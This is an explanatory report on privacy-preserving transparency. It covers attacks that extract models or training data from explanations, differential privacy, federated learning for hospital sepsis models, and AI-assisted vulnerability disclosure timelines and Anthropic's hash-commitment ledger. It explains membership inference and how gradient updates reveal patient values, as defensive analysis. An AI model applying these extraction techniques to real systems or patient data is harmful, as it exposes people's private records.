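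Counterfactuals can be just as revealing for some kinds of model. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactuals that each gave the smallest change needed to alter a decision. Someone with a copy can game the model more easily, because its complexity no longer offers much protection. A bank can't remove this risk entirely by withholding explanations, since attackers can run LIME themselves on any model that answers their queries.

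### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the results of a computation. Take two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except for one record, and a computation *M* that includes some randomness, such as training a model with added noise. *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

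Here ε (epsilon) sets how far the probabilities can differ, with smaller values giving more privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. The limit holds for any attack, including future ones, because *S* can stand for the result "the attacker flags this person".

Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, 1 per cent of whom are in the training data. The attack flags 10 per cent of members and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, much like the attack on LIME in DeepLeak. It therefore flags 100 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 others, so the probability that a flagged person is a member is about 50 per cent, up from 1 per cent before the attack.

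If the developer trains the model with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that still flags 0.1 per cent of non-members can flag at most e × 0.1 per cent, or about 0.27 per cent, of members. It then flags fewer than 3 members and the same 99 non-members, so the probability that a flagged person is a member falls to about 2.7 per cent. The attacker started from 1 per cent and so has learned little.

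The guarantee weakens quickly as ε rises. The table shows the same calculation for the ε values that Ezzeddine and colleagues used, along with the accuracy of their models.

| ε | Most members an attack can flag | Highest probability that a flagged person is a member | Accuracy of brain-signal model | Accuracy of indoor location model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | All | 91% | 96% | 100% |
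| 10 | Practically all | 91% | 90% | 86% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 60% | 88% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 17% | 87% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 82% | 40% |

At ε = 5 the formula doesn't rule out the attack in the example. The formula describes the worst case, and real attacks are often much less successful, so training with a large ε may still help in practice. But a developer that calls a model "differentially private" without stating ε has promised very little.

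### What the protection costs

The usual way of training such models lowers their accuracy. At each step, developers calculate a gradient for every record in a random batch, scale down any that exceeds a set size, and add random noise to the average. This limits the influence of any one record, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn from rare cases. At ε = 1, the brain-signal model, which has 14 inputs, lost 14 percentage points of accuracy, while the location model, which has 529 inputs, lost 60.

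Explanations degraded less in this experiment. The counterfactuals for the brain-signal model stayed about as close to the original records as before. But even a close counterfactual is of little use when the model is wrong most of the time. Oksuz and colleagues also cite image experiments in which private training substantially damaged both the predictions and the explanations.

The guarantee from private training covers only what the model learned from the data. An explanation calculated from the private model alone can't weaken that guarantee, but one that also uses the training records can. This may explain a result from Ezzeddine and colleagues, whose counterfactual generator had its own access to those records. At ε = 3, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy on the brain-signal model from 27 to 79 per cent, slightly above its accuracy against the unprotected model. Private training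 also doesn't protect the details of a new applicant or keep the model secret.

Altering the explanations takes fewer resources than changing the model. For explanation methods with adjustable settings, Ben Hmida and colleagues changed those settings. For the others, they limited extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added noise. The table shows how many members of the CIFAR-10 training set their attack identified after these changes, with the share of non-members wrongly flagged still at 0.1 per cent.

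| Explanation method | No defence | Altered explanations | Private training (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 10.26% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| Integrated Gradients (gradients added up along a path) | 4.88% | 0.34% | 0.70% |
| ProtoDash (representative examples) | 14.90% | 0.00% | 13.84% |
| Anchors | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |

Private training reduced the three models' performance by 2.5 to 10 per cent, whereas altering the explanations didn't reduce it at all. Private training also gave little protection to ProtoDash, probably because that method picks out actual examples, which adding noise to the model doesn't disguise.

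Ben Hmida and colleagues report that altered explanations became at most 3.3 per cent less useful on average. But they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that gave every feature a score of zero would score perfectly on that measure but be useless to a loan officer. Nobody asked loan officers or applicants whether the altered explanations still helped them, so it is unknown how much usefulness was lost in practice. The defence is also not guaranteed to withstand a better attack, and an attacker may be able to average out the noise by requesting the same explanation many times.

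Query limits help against attackers who need thousands of answers to copy a model, but they do little against XposedMIA, which needs only one query per person after setup. A bank gets more protection by giving each recipient only the detail they need. An applicant can act on the two or three main reasons for a refusal and a counterfactual in round figures, and doesn't need precise gradients. An auditor looking for hidden use of race does need the precise scores, but can examine them on test applications that don't belong to real customers.

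## What can a medical AI system show without exposing its patients?

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs and often kills. Many hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. A doctor who receives an alert wants to know what raised the score, whether the software had the blood results it relies on, and how often such alerts are right. The hospital needs to know how well the software works on its own patients. A regulator has to judge whether the developer's claims hold at other hospitals and for every group of patients. A patient may want to know what staff did about the score, or whether the developer trained the software on their record.

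Almost all of these questions can be answered without someone else's record or the model's weights. From January 2025, US rules required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. All of these describe the tool or summarise many patients at once.

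### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that predicted sepsis from a weighted sum of facts about the patient. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In internal documents, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

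Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the AUC as 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 per cent), although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalisations. Only 12 per cent of the alerts were right, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

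Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic relied on billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria. One researcher said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that reacts to the order can do well in a test without giving the doctor any new information.

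Epic could have published the definition and the list of inputs without exposing any patient, and a hospital that knew both would have had good reason to doubt the advertised accuracy. The weights would probably also have revealed little about any one encounter, because the formula was simple and fitted to so many of them. The reasons for secrecy were therefore mainly commercial.

The study counted missed warnings, not deaths, and doctors may have recognised many of the missed cases themselves. The researchers found the problem using the model's scores and their own hospital's records, without needing to see inside the model. Other hospitals using the model also had its scores and their own records. Fuller disclosure would have given them a reason to run the same test, but they would still have needed to run it because the results varied so much from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level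 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found that it outperformed the old model at all four. The table shows the new version's results when each health system set the alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

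| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test because an early blood count was missing | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own figures for the new model, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, were about right this time. The paper's source for them is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic. But even with an accurate average from the developer, only a local test could show that Michigan should set its threshold at 14 and Emory at 37.

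The results may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. The study also didn't measure whether the model saved lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Results for small groups

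Wong and colleagues also compared the new model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those explained by the groups' different rates of sepsis. Each health system analysed its own records and shared only the results, so no patient data moved between them.

Tables of results can still reveal something about individuals. The paper reports that Oregon recorded 11 encounters in which the patient's sex was unknown, none of which involved sepsis. Anyone who knew that a patient was among the 11 would learn that the patient didn't meet the criteria for sepsis. That disclosure is fairly harmless, but the same pattern in a table about HIV or pregnancy might not be.

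Leaving out the small number doesn't always hide it. If a hospital reports 600 cases in total and 593 in its larger groups, a reader can work out that the missing group had 7. The hospital would have to hide a second number or merge the small group with another. Frequent updates create a similar problem, because a reader who sees a running total rise from 11 to 12 in a week can tell that one patient was added.

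Small groups are also where a hospital most needs to look for faults, and where its own data are least informative. MetroHealth had 7 sepsis cases among patients in the study's "other" race category. If a model caught 4 of them, its true detection rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent. Combining counts from many hospitals would narrow that range and make it harder to identify any patient from the total.

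### Training a model without pooling the records

Hospitals can train a model together in much the same way. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its records and shares only what its copy of the model has learned from them:

1. A coordinator sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients for a short time.
3. Each hospital sends back its changed weights, or the difference from the starting weights, which is called an update.
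4. The coordinator averages the results, giving more influence to hospitals with more patients, and sends out the new model for another round.

For a single weight, the average is

new weight = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … )

where *n*₁ is the number of patients at hospital 1 and *w*₁ is the weight it arrived at. If one hospital with 3,000 patients arrives at 0.50 and another with 1,000 arrives at 0.10, the new weight is 0.40.

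The records never leave the building, but an update can give them away. Suppose a simple model predicts that a patient has probability *p* of sepsis, and *y* is 1 if the patient develops it and 0 if not. When the hospital trains on that one patient, the gradients are

gradient for each weight = (*p* − *y*) × the patient's value for that input

gradient for the constant term = *p* − *y*

Dividing the gradient for a feature by the gradient for the constant term gives the patient's value for that feature. If the gradient is −0.8 for the constant term, −56 for age and −3.2 for lactate, the patient is 70 years old with a lactate level of 4.0. Lactate is a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis. The minus sign on the constant term shows that *y* was 1, so the coordinator also learns that this person had sepsis.

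Hospitals normally train on many patients' records before sending a model update, which blends the patients' details together. But an attacker can search for a set of records that would have produced the same update, and is more likely to succeed when the update comes from few records. The finished model can also leak information, because membership inference, which tests whether a person's record was in the training data, works however the hospitals trained the model.

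Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the coordinator. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 5, 3 and 7 for a certain weight. The first and second share 20, the first and third share −8, and the second and third share 11.

| Hospital | Update | Random numbers | What the coordinator receives |
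|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | + 20 − 8 | 17 |
| Second | 3 | − 20 + 11 | −6 |
| Third | 7 | + 8 − 11 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The coordinator gets the right total but can't tell what any one hospital contributed. This protects a hospital only if several take part, because with two, each could subtract its own update from the total and find the other's.

Hiding each hospital's updates also makes faults harder to trace. If one hospital records temperatures in Fahrenheit while the others use Celsius, its updates will damage the shared model, and the coordinator can't tell which hospital is responsible. To work around this, each hospital can test every new version on its own patients' data and report only the score.

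The total may still reveal something about a patient with an unusual record. Hospitals can limit this by capping each patient's influence on the total and adding random noise, which guarantees differential privacy if they choose the cap and the amount of noise correctly. They also have to decide whom the guarantee covers, because one that covers each patient may still let an attacker learn that a certain hospital took part, or that many of its patients had a certain disease.

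The noise reduces accuracy most for small groups. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a rare condition, and each patient can shift a weight by at most 1. The 9,900 patients without the condition can shift it by up to 9,900 in total, and the 100 with it by up to 100. Noise of about 50 is tiny compared with 9,900 but half of 100. The model's overall accuracy might barely change while its predictions for the 100 become much worse. A hospital that adds noise should therefore publish the model's accuracy for each group with and without it. Otherwise, predictions for patients with rare conditions may become less accurate without anyone noticing.

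Sometimes organisations hold different facts about the same people, as a hospital and an insurer do. Allana and colleagues, who ran experiments on protecting explanations, describe a design by Wu and colleagues that trains decision trees across such organisations and encrypts what they exchange. The design resisted attempts to infer sensitive facts about the people in the data. Molhoek and Laanen developed a similar approach for counterfactuals, so that two organisations could jointly tell someone what would have changed a decision.

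### Showing a doctor similar patients

A doctor looking at an uncertain chest X-ray might want to see past cases that the model rates as similar, along with their diagnoses. If those images all came from one type of scanner, the doctor could tell that the model was matching images by scanner rather than by medical findings. But an X-ray may show an unusual implant or an old injury that identifies the patient, even without a name attached.

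One option is to show artificial cases. Allana and colleagues cite work by Campos and colleagues, who used an image generator to create substitutes for medical training images, then removed any that looked too similar to a real one. They needed this filter because a generator can reproduce images it was trained on. But filtering also makes it harder to show realistic cases, because it removes the images most like those of real patients. For a rare disease with a dozen known cases, the generator may produce little besides copies and inaccurate images.

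A doctor also can't check what happened to an artificial patient after treatment, as they could with a real one. Artificial cases can illustrate what the model treats as similar, but they aren't evidence that its judgement is right.

Doctors often need statistics about similar past patients more than images of them. For example, a system could report that 12 of the 40 past patients most similar to this one developed sepsis, which doesn't expose any of them if the group is large enough. If the doctor needs the images, the hospital could restrict them to its own staff, who already work under its confidentiality rules. A developer that sells the same product to hundreds of hospitals shouldn't include one hospital's patient records in it.

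### Has the model memorised its patients?

Before releasing a model or its explanations, a hospital should check how much the model has retained about individual patients. This depends heavily on training, since Stibbe and colleagues reliably recovered patients' labels only from a model they had overtrained on a small group. A single worrying prediction, such as the one about alcohol abuse that Tonekaboni and colleagues described, isn't enough to show that a model has retained a patient's data. The hospital would need to compare it with predictions for similar patients who weren't in the training data.

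The number of patients matters in ordinary hospital models too. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, notes that small groups of patients often lead to more memorisation. Adjusting a model like Epic's second version to one hospital's patients can make it more accurate there, but it also gives each of those patients more influence on the model. Its decision trees may even contain branches that only a few patients followed. Sharing the weights of a locally adjusted model could therefore be riskier than sharing those of the original.

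Few hospitals have staff who can test for this. Eniolade examined whether AI agents could do it instead, giving each agent a trained clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions for four tests:

- change the inputs slightly, in the direction most likely to mislead the model, and measure how far its accuracy falls;
- train four shadow models and use them to guess which patients were in the training data;
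- compare predicted risks with what happened, since about 70 per cent of patients given a 70 per cent risk of dying should die;
- start from 50 patients and count how many small steps it takes to reverse each prediction.

The agent had to write the code, run it and combine the results into a score out of 100. Eniolade used six models, three trained on breast cancer data and three on intensive care records. Each agent audited every model three times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each produced the correct result in all 18 runs, at an average cost of 67 and 44 cents a run, respectively. OpenAI's older GPT-4o succeeded in 11. In the other seven, it stopped before writing a report, made an arithmetic mistake or submitted an empty file.

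This shows that agents can cheaply carry out a privacy test that someone has already designed. Eniolade counted a run as correct if it matched a known answer, so the result doesn't show that agents can find a weakness the instructions don't mention. The scoring system is also Eniolade's own and hasn't been peer reviewed. As the paper acknowledges, attacks with shadow models can greatly underestimate how much a model leaks, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is safe.

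An automated audit can also leak patient data. Whatever the agent prints while working goes to the company that runs it, and an agent debugging its code might well print a few patients' records. A hospital could run the agent on its own computers, or let it see only totals and error messages.

### What the rules require

The 31 facts came from HTI-1, a rule that the US health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published in January 2024. Certification is voluntary for software developers, but more than 96 per cent of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers had to show the facts to the software's users but didn't have to publish them. They also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

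ONC has now removed both requirements. It proposed the change in December 2025 as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5, and published the final rule on 28 October 2026, to take effect on 28 December. ONC had received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal, and TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the requirements. ONC did drop other parts of the plan. It abolished 14 of the 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 it had planned to abolish, and kept those that protect the privacy and security of records.

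According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and other federal rules already dealt with the safety of algorithms. None of these reasons concerns patients' privacy. The point about clinicians is probably true, but some commenters replied that the information was mainly for the hospital staff who choose and monitor software.

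Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that commenters warned this moves the work from developers to their customers. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings rather than cut prices. A large hospital group may be able to insist on disclosure, but a small rural hospital with one realistic supplier may have to accept what it is offered.

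The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, but many of the predictive tools built into health records don't qualify as one. Under a 2016 law, one condition for staying outside FDA review is that clinicians can examine the basis for the software's recommendations themselves. This gives developers a reason to explain individual recommendations, though a hospital can't learn from such an explanation how often the tool is wrong. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They advise developers to describe a device's purpose, performance and limitations in a form that suits each audience.

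Simple totals can reveal a lot about a medical AI system, as the US government's own use of AI shows. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, is trying out AI in six states to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. The companies that run the systems earn part of their pay from the savings on refusals. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit cover the scheme's first three months. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and that human review raised the figure to 84 per cent. Reviewers overturned more than half of the AI's decisions not to approve. Officials could have published those two percentages from the start without identifying anyone.

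### Dividing up one hospital's model

Suppose a hospital and five others have trained a sepsis model together, and the hospital has adjusted it to its own patients. It could divide the information like this:

| Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|
| The public | What the model is for, which inputs it uses and how it defines sepsis; missed cases and false alarms by group, with small groups merged; the dates of updates; how often staff override its alerts |
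| The clinician | This patient's score and the main reasons for it; any missing test results; how often alerts at this level have been right in this hospital |
| The auditor | Every prediction beside its outcome, with names replaced by codes; the results of privacy tests; the means to query and retrain the model on the hospital's computers |
| Nobody | Each hospital's separate training updates; the list of patients that a privacy test identified as being in the training data |

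Publishing a model's definition of sepsis and its list of inputs lets outsiders spot the problem that affected Epic's first model. Patients are unlikely to game the model, because they gain nothing by faking a blood test to look septic. If the developer objects that the inputs are a trade secret, the hospital can settle that commercial claim in the contract before buying the model.

The clinician's screen should show missing tests prominently, because a doctor who sees a low score without that warning could take it as reassurance. Epic advises against relying on its second model during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count. At Michigan, that would have left 30 per cent of sepsis cases without a reliable score before the sepsis began.

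The auditor needs individual records because totals can hide faults. A model could catch 60 per cent of cases in every reported group and still miss nearly everyone who arrives at night. Replacing names with codes doesn't make the records anonymous, since a date of admission and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify someone. The auditor should therefore work inside the hospital and take away only results.

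Nobody needs to keep the separate updates after the coordinator adds them up, and with secure aggregation the coordinator never sees them. The auditor should report how many patients the privacy test identified, then delete the list of those patients, because an attacker would try to produce the same list.

Patients should be able to see their own scores and what staff did in response. If a patient asks whether the hospital trained the model on their record, the hospital should confirm their identity and then tell them. Without that check, a stranger could find out whether the patient's record was in the training data without needing a membership inference attack.

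## How long should the details of a security flaw be withheld?

The details of a software flaw need to be withheld only until people have installed a fix. After that, publishing them does little harm and lets other programmers learn from them. The usual arrangement is called coordinated disclosure, and Anthropic follows it when it reports flaws to maintainers.

### From private report to publication

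Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes how this works for most software. With the finder's own publication added at the end, the steps are:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the company or volunteers who maintain the software, either directly or through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center.
2. The maintainers check the report. If the flaw is real, an authorised organisation reserves a CVE identifier, a number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
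3. The maintainers write and test a fix while the details stay private. This period is the disclosure window, and it often lasts up to 90 days.
4. The maintainers release the fix, usually with a security notice, and the CVE record becomes public.
5. The finder publishes the full technical details, often after giving users some time to install the fix.

If the maintainers miss the deadline, the finder may publish anyway, even though attackers then get the details before defenders have a fix. Without the threat of publication, a company can put off a repair indefinitely, while customers who don't know about the flaw bear most of the risk.

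The risk of secrecy also builds up over time, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose attackers have a 5 per cent chance of discovering and exploiting a secret flaw in each quarter of a year. Publishing it immediately, with no fix available, carries a one-off 30 per cent chance of exploitation. If nobody fixes the flaw, the chance that attackers have exploited it after *n* quarters is

risk of secrecy = 1 − 0.95^*n*

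The table adds a second case, in which attackers have a 10 per cent chance each quarter.

| Quarters kept secret | Risk at 5% a quarter | Risk at 10% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 34.4% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 46.9% |
| 7 | 30.2% | 52.2% |

If the risk is 5 per cent each quarter, the cumulative risk passes 30 per cent after seven quarters, and keeping the unfixed flaw secret becomes the worse choice. If the risk is 10 per cent each quarter, this happens after four quarters.

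Waiting makes sense only if someone uses the time to fix the flaw. A finder who waits six quarters and then publishes a flaw that is still unfixed adds the risk of publication to the risk already run, for a total of 48.5 per cent. A deadline is therefore worth having if it speeds up the fix. Suppose a company would take two years without a deadline, which gives a risk of 33.7 per cent. A one-quarter deadline that the company has an 80 per cent chance of meeting reduces the risk to 10.7 per cent. But if the flaw is in the hands of volunteers who need two quarters however hard they work, a rigid one-quarter deadline raises the risk from 9.8 to 33.5 per cent.

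### Why deadlines are getting shorter

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then 30 more for users to install the fix. It now publishes after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Project Zero will cut the 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

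Anthropic announced its own change on 16 November 2026. The table compares Anthropic's old rules with those in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | Flaws reported before 1 January 2027 | Flaws reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
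| Deadline if attackers are already exploiting the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait after a fix before publishing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Time without a reply before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |

Both organisations argue that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw during the window. In the invented example, that means moving from the 5 per cent column to the 10 per cent one. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as seeing "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", but the quotation gives no figure. Some outside evidence comes from Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, which found several flaws that maintainers seemed to have fixed before Anthropic reported them. It also mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library,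 that another firm had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether severe flaws should have shorter deadlines. Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. A more severe flaw lets attackers do more damage, but the increase is the same whether they discover the flaw themselves or read about it. If exploitation did twice as much damage, the harm from both risks in the example would double, and secrecy would still become the worse choice after seven quarters. A better reason for shorter deadlines for severe flaws is that they help overworked maintainers decide which flaws to fix first.

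Those maintainers may not be able to work faster. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted by ITPro, predicts that they will "burn out and give up". Anthropic offers a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress, suggests a patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have set up Akrites, a shared response team for important open-source projects.

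A 30-day deadline suits a large company with its own security staff better than a volunteer project with dozens of reports waiting. For the volunteers, the agreed pace of reports probably matters more than the deadline, because 30 days may be reasonable for fixing one flaw but is not for fixing forty.

The 30-day wait after a fix protects users less than it once did. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and AI can help them turn the difference into a working attack. Withholding the full explanation still slows down less capable attackers, but users who postpone the update during those 30 days remain at risk.

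### What Anthropic has found and reported

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 the figures were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after the firms' review | 1,862 |
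| Reported directly by Anthropic, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't easily reach the affected code. It doesn't cover the 3,225 direct reports, which make up nearly two-thirds of the total and may include false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

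Most of the delay comes before the disclosure window opens. The deadline runs from the day the maintainer receives the report, so it doesn't apply to the tens of thousands of candidate flaws that nobody has reported. Anthropic acknowledges knowing of many confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. In the invented example, such flaws stay secret with no chance of a fix.

The backlog is also growing. When Garrity examined the figures, about three weeks after Anthropic launched the accompanying ledger, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of 23,019 candidate flaws. He estimated that working through the list at that pace would take about 2.4 years. By November, Anthropic had reported about 3,500 more, but its models had produced nearly 15,000 new candidates. If a flaw waits a year to be reported, shortening the window from 90 to 30 days does not reduce that wait.

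### How the ledger works

Anthropic can't publish an unfixed flaw, but it wants to be able to prove later that it had already found the flaw, so it uses hash commitments. A hash function turns a document of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, here 512 bits. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the fingerprint or to write a second document with the same one.

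For each finding, Anthropic writes a document in a standard format with the project's name, the flaw's location, a technical description, steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings. Anthropic posts the document's fingerprint in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November, and adds information in stages.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer has the report | The fingerprint and the date of the commitment |
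| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of flaw and, normally, the original document |

Anyone can then calculate the document's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the ledger. If they match, the document hasn't changed since Anthropic published the fingerprint.

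The length of the document helps keep it secret, because nobody can guess a full technical description and check the guess against the fingerprint. If Anthropic instead published the fingerprint of just the project's name, an attacker could calculate the fingerprints of a few thousand well-known projects and look for a match.

A match between a document and its published fingerprint proves that the document existed when the fingerprint became public, but not that anything in it is true. Anthropic takes commitment dates from its own records and notes that these dates can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the fingerprint. An outsider can therefore be sure only of the date when someone independent first saved a copy of the ledger.

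A company could also publish the fingerprints of a thousand documents and later reveal only the hundred that proved correct. The ledger makes this harder because Anthropic promises never to remove a fingerprint and marks withdrawn findings as withdrawn. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public sees only the fingerprint and the date, and can't find out what was wrong.

A valid commitment does not guarantee that the total number of reports is accurate. The total was lower in November than in October because Anthropic had discovered that many of its findings were duplicates. Each duplicate could have had a valid fingerprint even though the earlier total was too high.

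In *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, Syed and Khan (2026) propose that separate organisations check whether a flaw is real by repeating the attack under three conditions. The attack should succeed against the vulnerable version, fail against the fixed version, and fail when the tester replaces the hostile input with a harmless one. The harmless input rules out, for example, a program that crashes on any input. Syed and Khan tested only the rules for authorising disclosure, on 675 cases they had constructed themselves, so their work doesn't show how well the scheme would work on real reports.

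### Could outsiders check the headline claims?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, it claimed to have found thousands of high-severity ones. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that Anthropic couldn't give details because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify", so they offered hash commitments. They also reported that outside experts who reviewed 198 findings agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

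Garrity was not satisfied, because the announcement had named only one CVE and that one was missing from the ledger. The ledger showed just 27 fixed flaws. Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline, and another 168 would reach it within a month. The ledger gave severity ratings but not the standard measurements behind them, so readers couldn't tell why Claude's ratings differed from other people's. Anthropic had already acknowledged that Claude's ratings tended to be too high.

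Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. The missing CVE is now on the dashboard, and outside bodies and maintainers have issued 733 identifiers for findings in the ledger. These identifiers are better evidence than a fingerprint because someone other than Anthropic had to accept the report. But they cover flaws of every severity and fall well short of the thousands claimed, so that claim still depends mainly on ratings by Anthropic and firms it pays.

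In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that were already past the deadline. Each extension may make sense for the software's users, but a deadline that Anthropic regularly extends puts less pressure on maintainers and gives outsiders less to check.

### Announcing that a flaw exists

Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Project Zero began publishing a notice within a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor. Each notice names the vendor and product and gives the date of the report and the date the disclosure deadline expires, but includes no technical details.

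These notices let outsiders see which vendor is running late and whether Google keeps to its own deadline. Customers can prepare to install an update, and companies that build the affected product into their own can ask about it. Anthropic's ledger omits the project's name until the window ends, so none of this is possible before then.

An early notice also tells attackers where to look. This matters little for a web browser, which everyone assumes has undiscovered flaws, but it could matter much more for a small library that nobody had thought of attacking. Searching for flaws has also become cheaper. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 and found dozens of problems. An early notice therefore makes most sense for a large product whose owner can respond quickly. For a small volunteer project, publishing only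 a fingerprint is safer until the fix is ready.

### Giving defenders the tool first

Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview itself. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a dozen organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic's own security staff, to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations gained access in June.

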